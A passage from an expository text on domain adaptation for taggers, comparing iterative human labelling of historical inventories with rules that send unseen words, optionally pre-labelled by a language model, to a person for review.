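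The tagging results are better evidence that labels from the target domain work, although accuracy on parts of speech fell to 74.3% after the first round and stayed below the starting model's until the fourth. Most of the drop came from prepositions. The starting model labelled 98.1% of them correctly, but the model from the second round labelled only 3.7% correctly and often took *de* and *in* for conjunctions or numerals. The corrected labels for these words were right, but each new model started afresh on a small, unbalanced sample. Keeping the old labelled text in the training set might have prevented some of the drop.

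Pizzorno's time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes in the first round to 0.50 in the last. These times included correcting the grammatical structure of each sentence, so correcting only the tags should be faster. Accuracy reached 91.7% after six rounds and 27 hours.

Other texts may need more examples. Nearly nine in ten of the inventories' sentences start with the word *item*, and ten tag patterns cover 44% of all sentences, so a model can learn most of the structure from a small sample. The taggers were older models without a pretrained transformer, and a tagger with one might have needed fewer examples. Pizzorno chose sentences at random within length groups and leaves open whether choosing them more selectively would save time. In the South African experiments, choosing sentences with many unseen words helped with isiZulu novels.

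Labelling is the best remedy when one tagger will process a large, uniform body of text. For a small archive, correcting everything is a realistic alternative. About 5,100 of the inventories' sentences remained after the ninth round, and correcting them at half a minute each would take another 42 hours.

### Sending unseen words to a person

A person can also check the tagger's output, concentrating on the words whose form is the least reliable guide to their label. The simplest rule is to check every word missing from the labelled source text. On the fan wiki that Hansen and van der Goot labelled, these unseen words made up 12% of the text and accounted for 53 of the Stanford tagger's roughly 121 errors, so checking them would have caught about 44% of the errors.

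Checking only the unseen words with irregular forms takes less work than checking all of them. A program can flag an unseen word if its ending or shape is rare in the source text, either overall or among names of the relevant type. This rule would flag *COVID-19* and *47, XXY* but miss *Adomite*, which has a regular form for a mineral. A second rule could flag unseen words whose sentences fit several labels. A program can estimate this by masking the word and measuring how evenly the tagger's probabilities are spread across the labels.

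Any review rule has to cover words that the tagger did not mark as names, because someone who reviews only the marked names will never see the ones it missed. Reviewing each word form once, instead of each occurrence, saves a lot of work. For example, a single decision that *COVID-19* is a disease would settle all of its more than 5,000 mentions in Kim and Kang's test sentences. Ambiguous names such as *Philadelphia* still need a decision in each sentence.

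This kind of review does not help with errors on familiar words, which made up about two thirds of the remaining errors after adaptation to Early Modern English. Names that have an unusual type in the *Mahābhārata* would also go unreviewed if they appeared in the labelled text with their usual type.

A large language model can label the flagged words first. In the *Padārtha* tests on the *Mahābhārata*, Gemini's recall on unseen names was between 55.6% and 67.2%, well above that of the fine-tuned taggers. A person can then review only the words that the tagger and the language model label differently, which reduces the work further but misses any word that both mislabel in the same way. This is a particular risk with names like *Adomite*, because several systems can assign the same wrong label based on the spelling.
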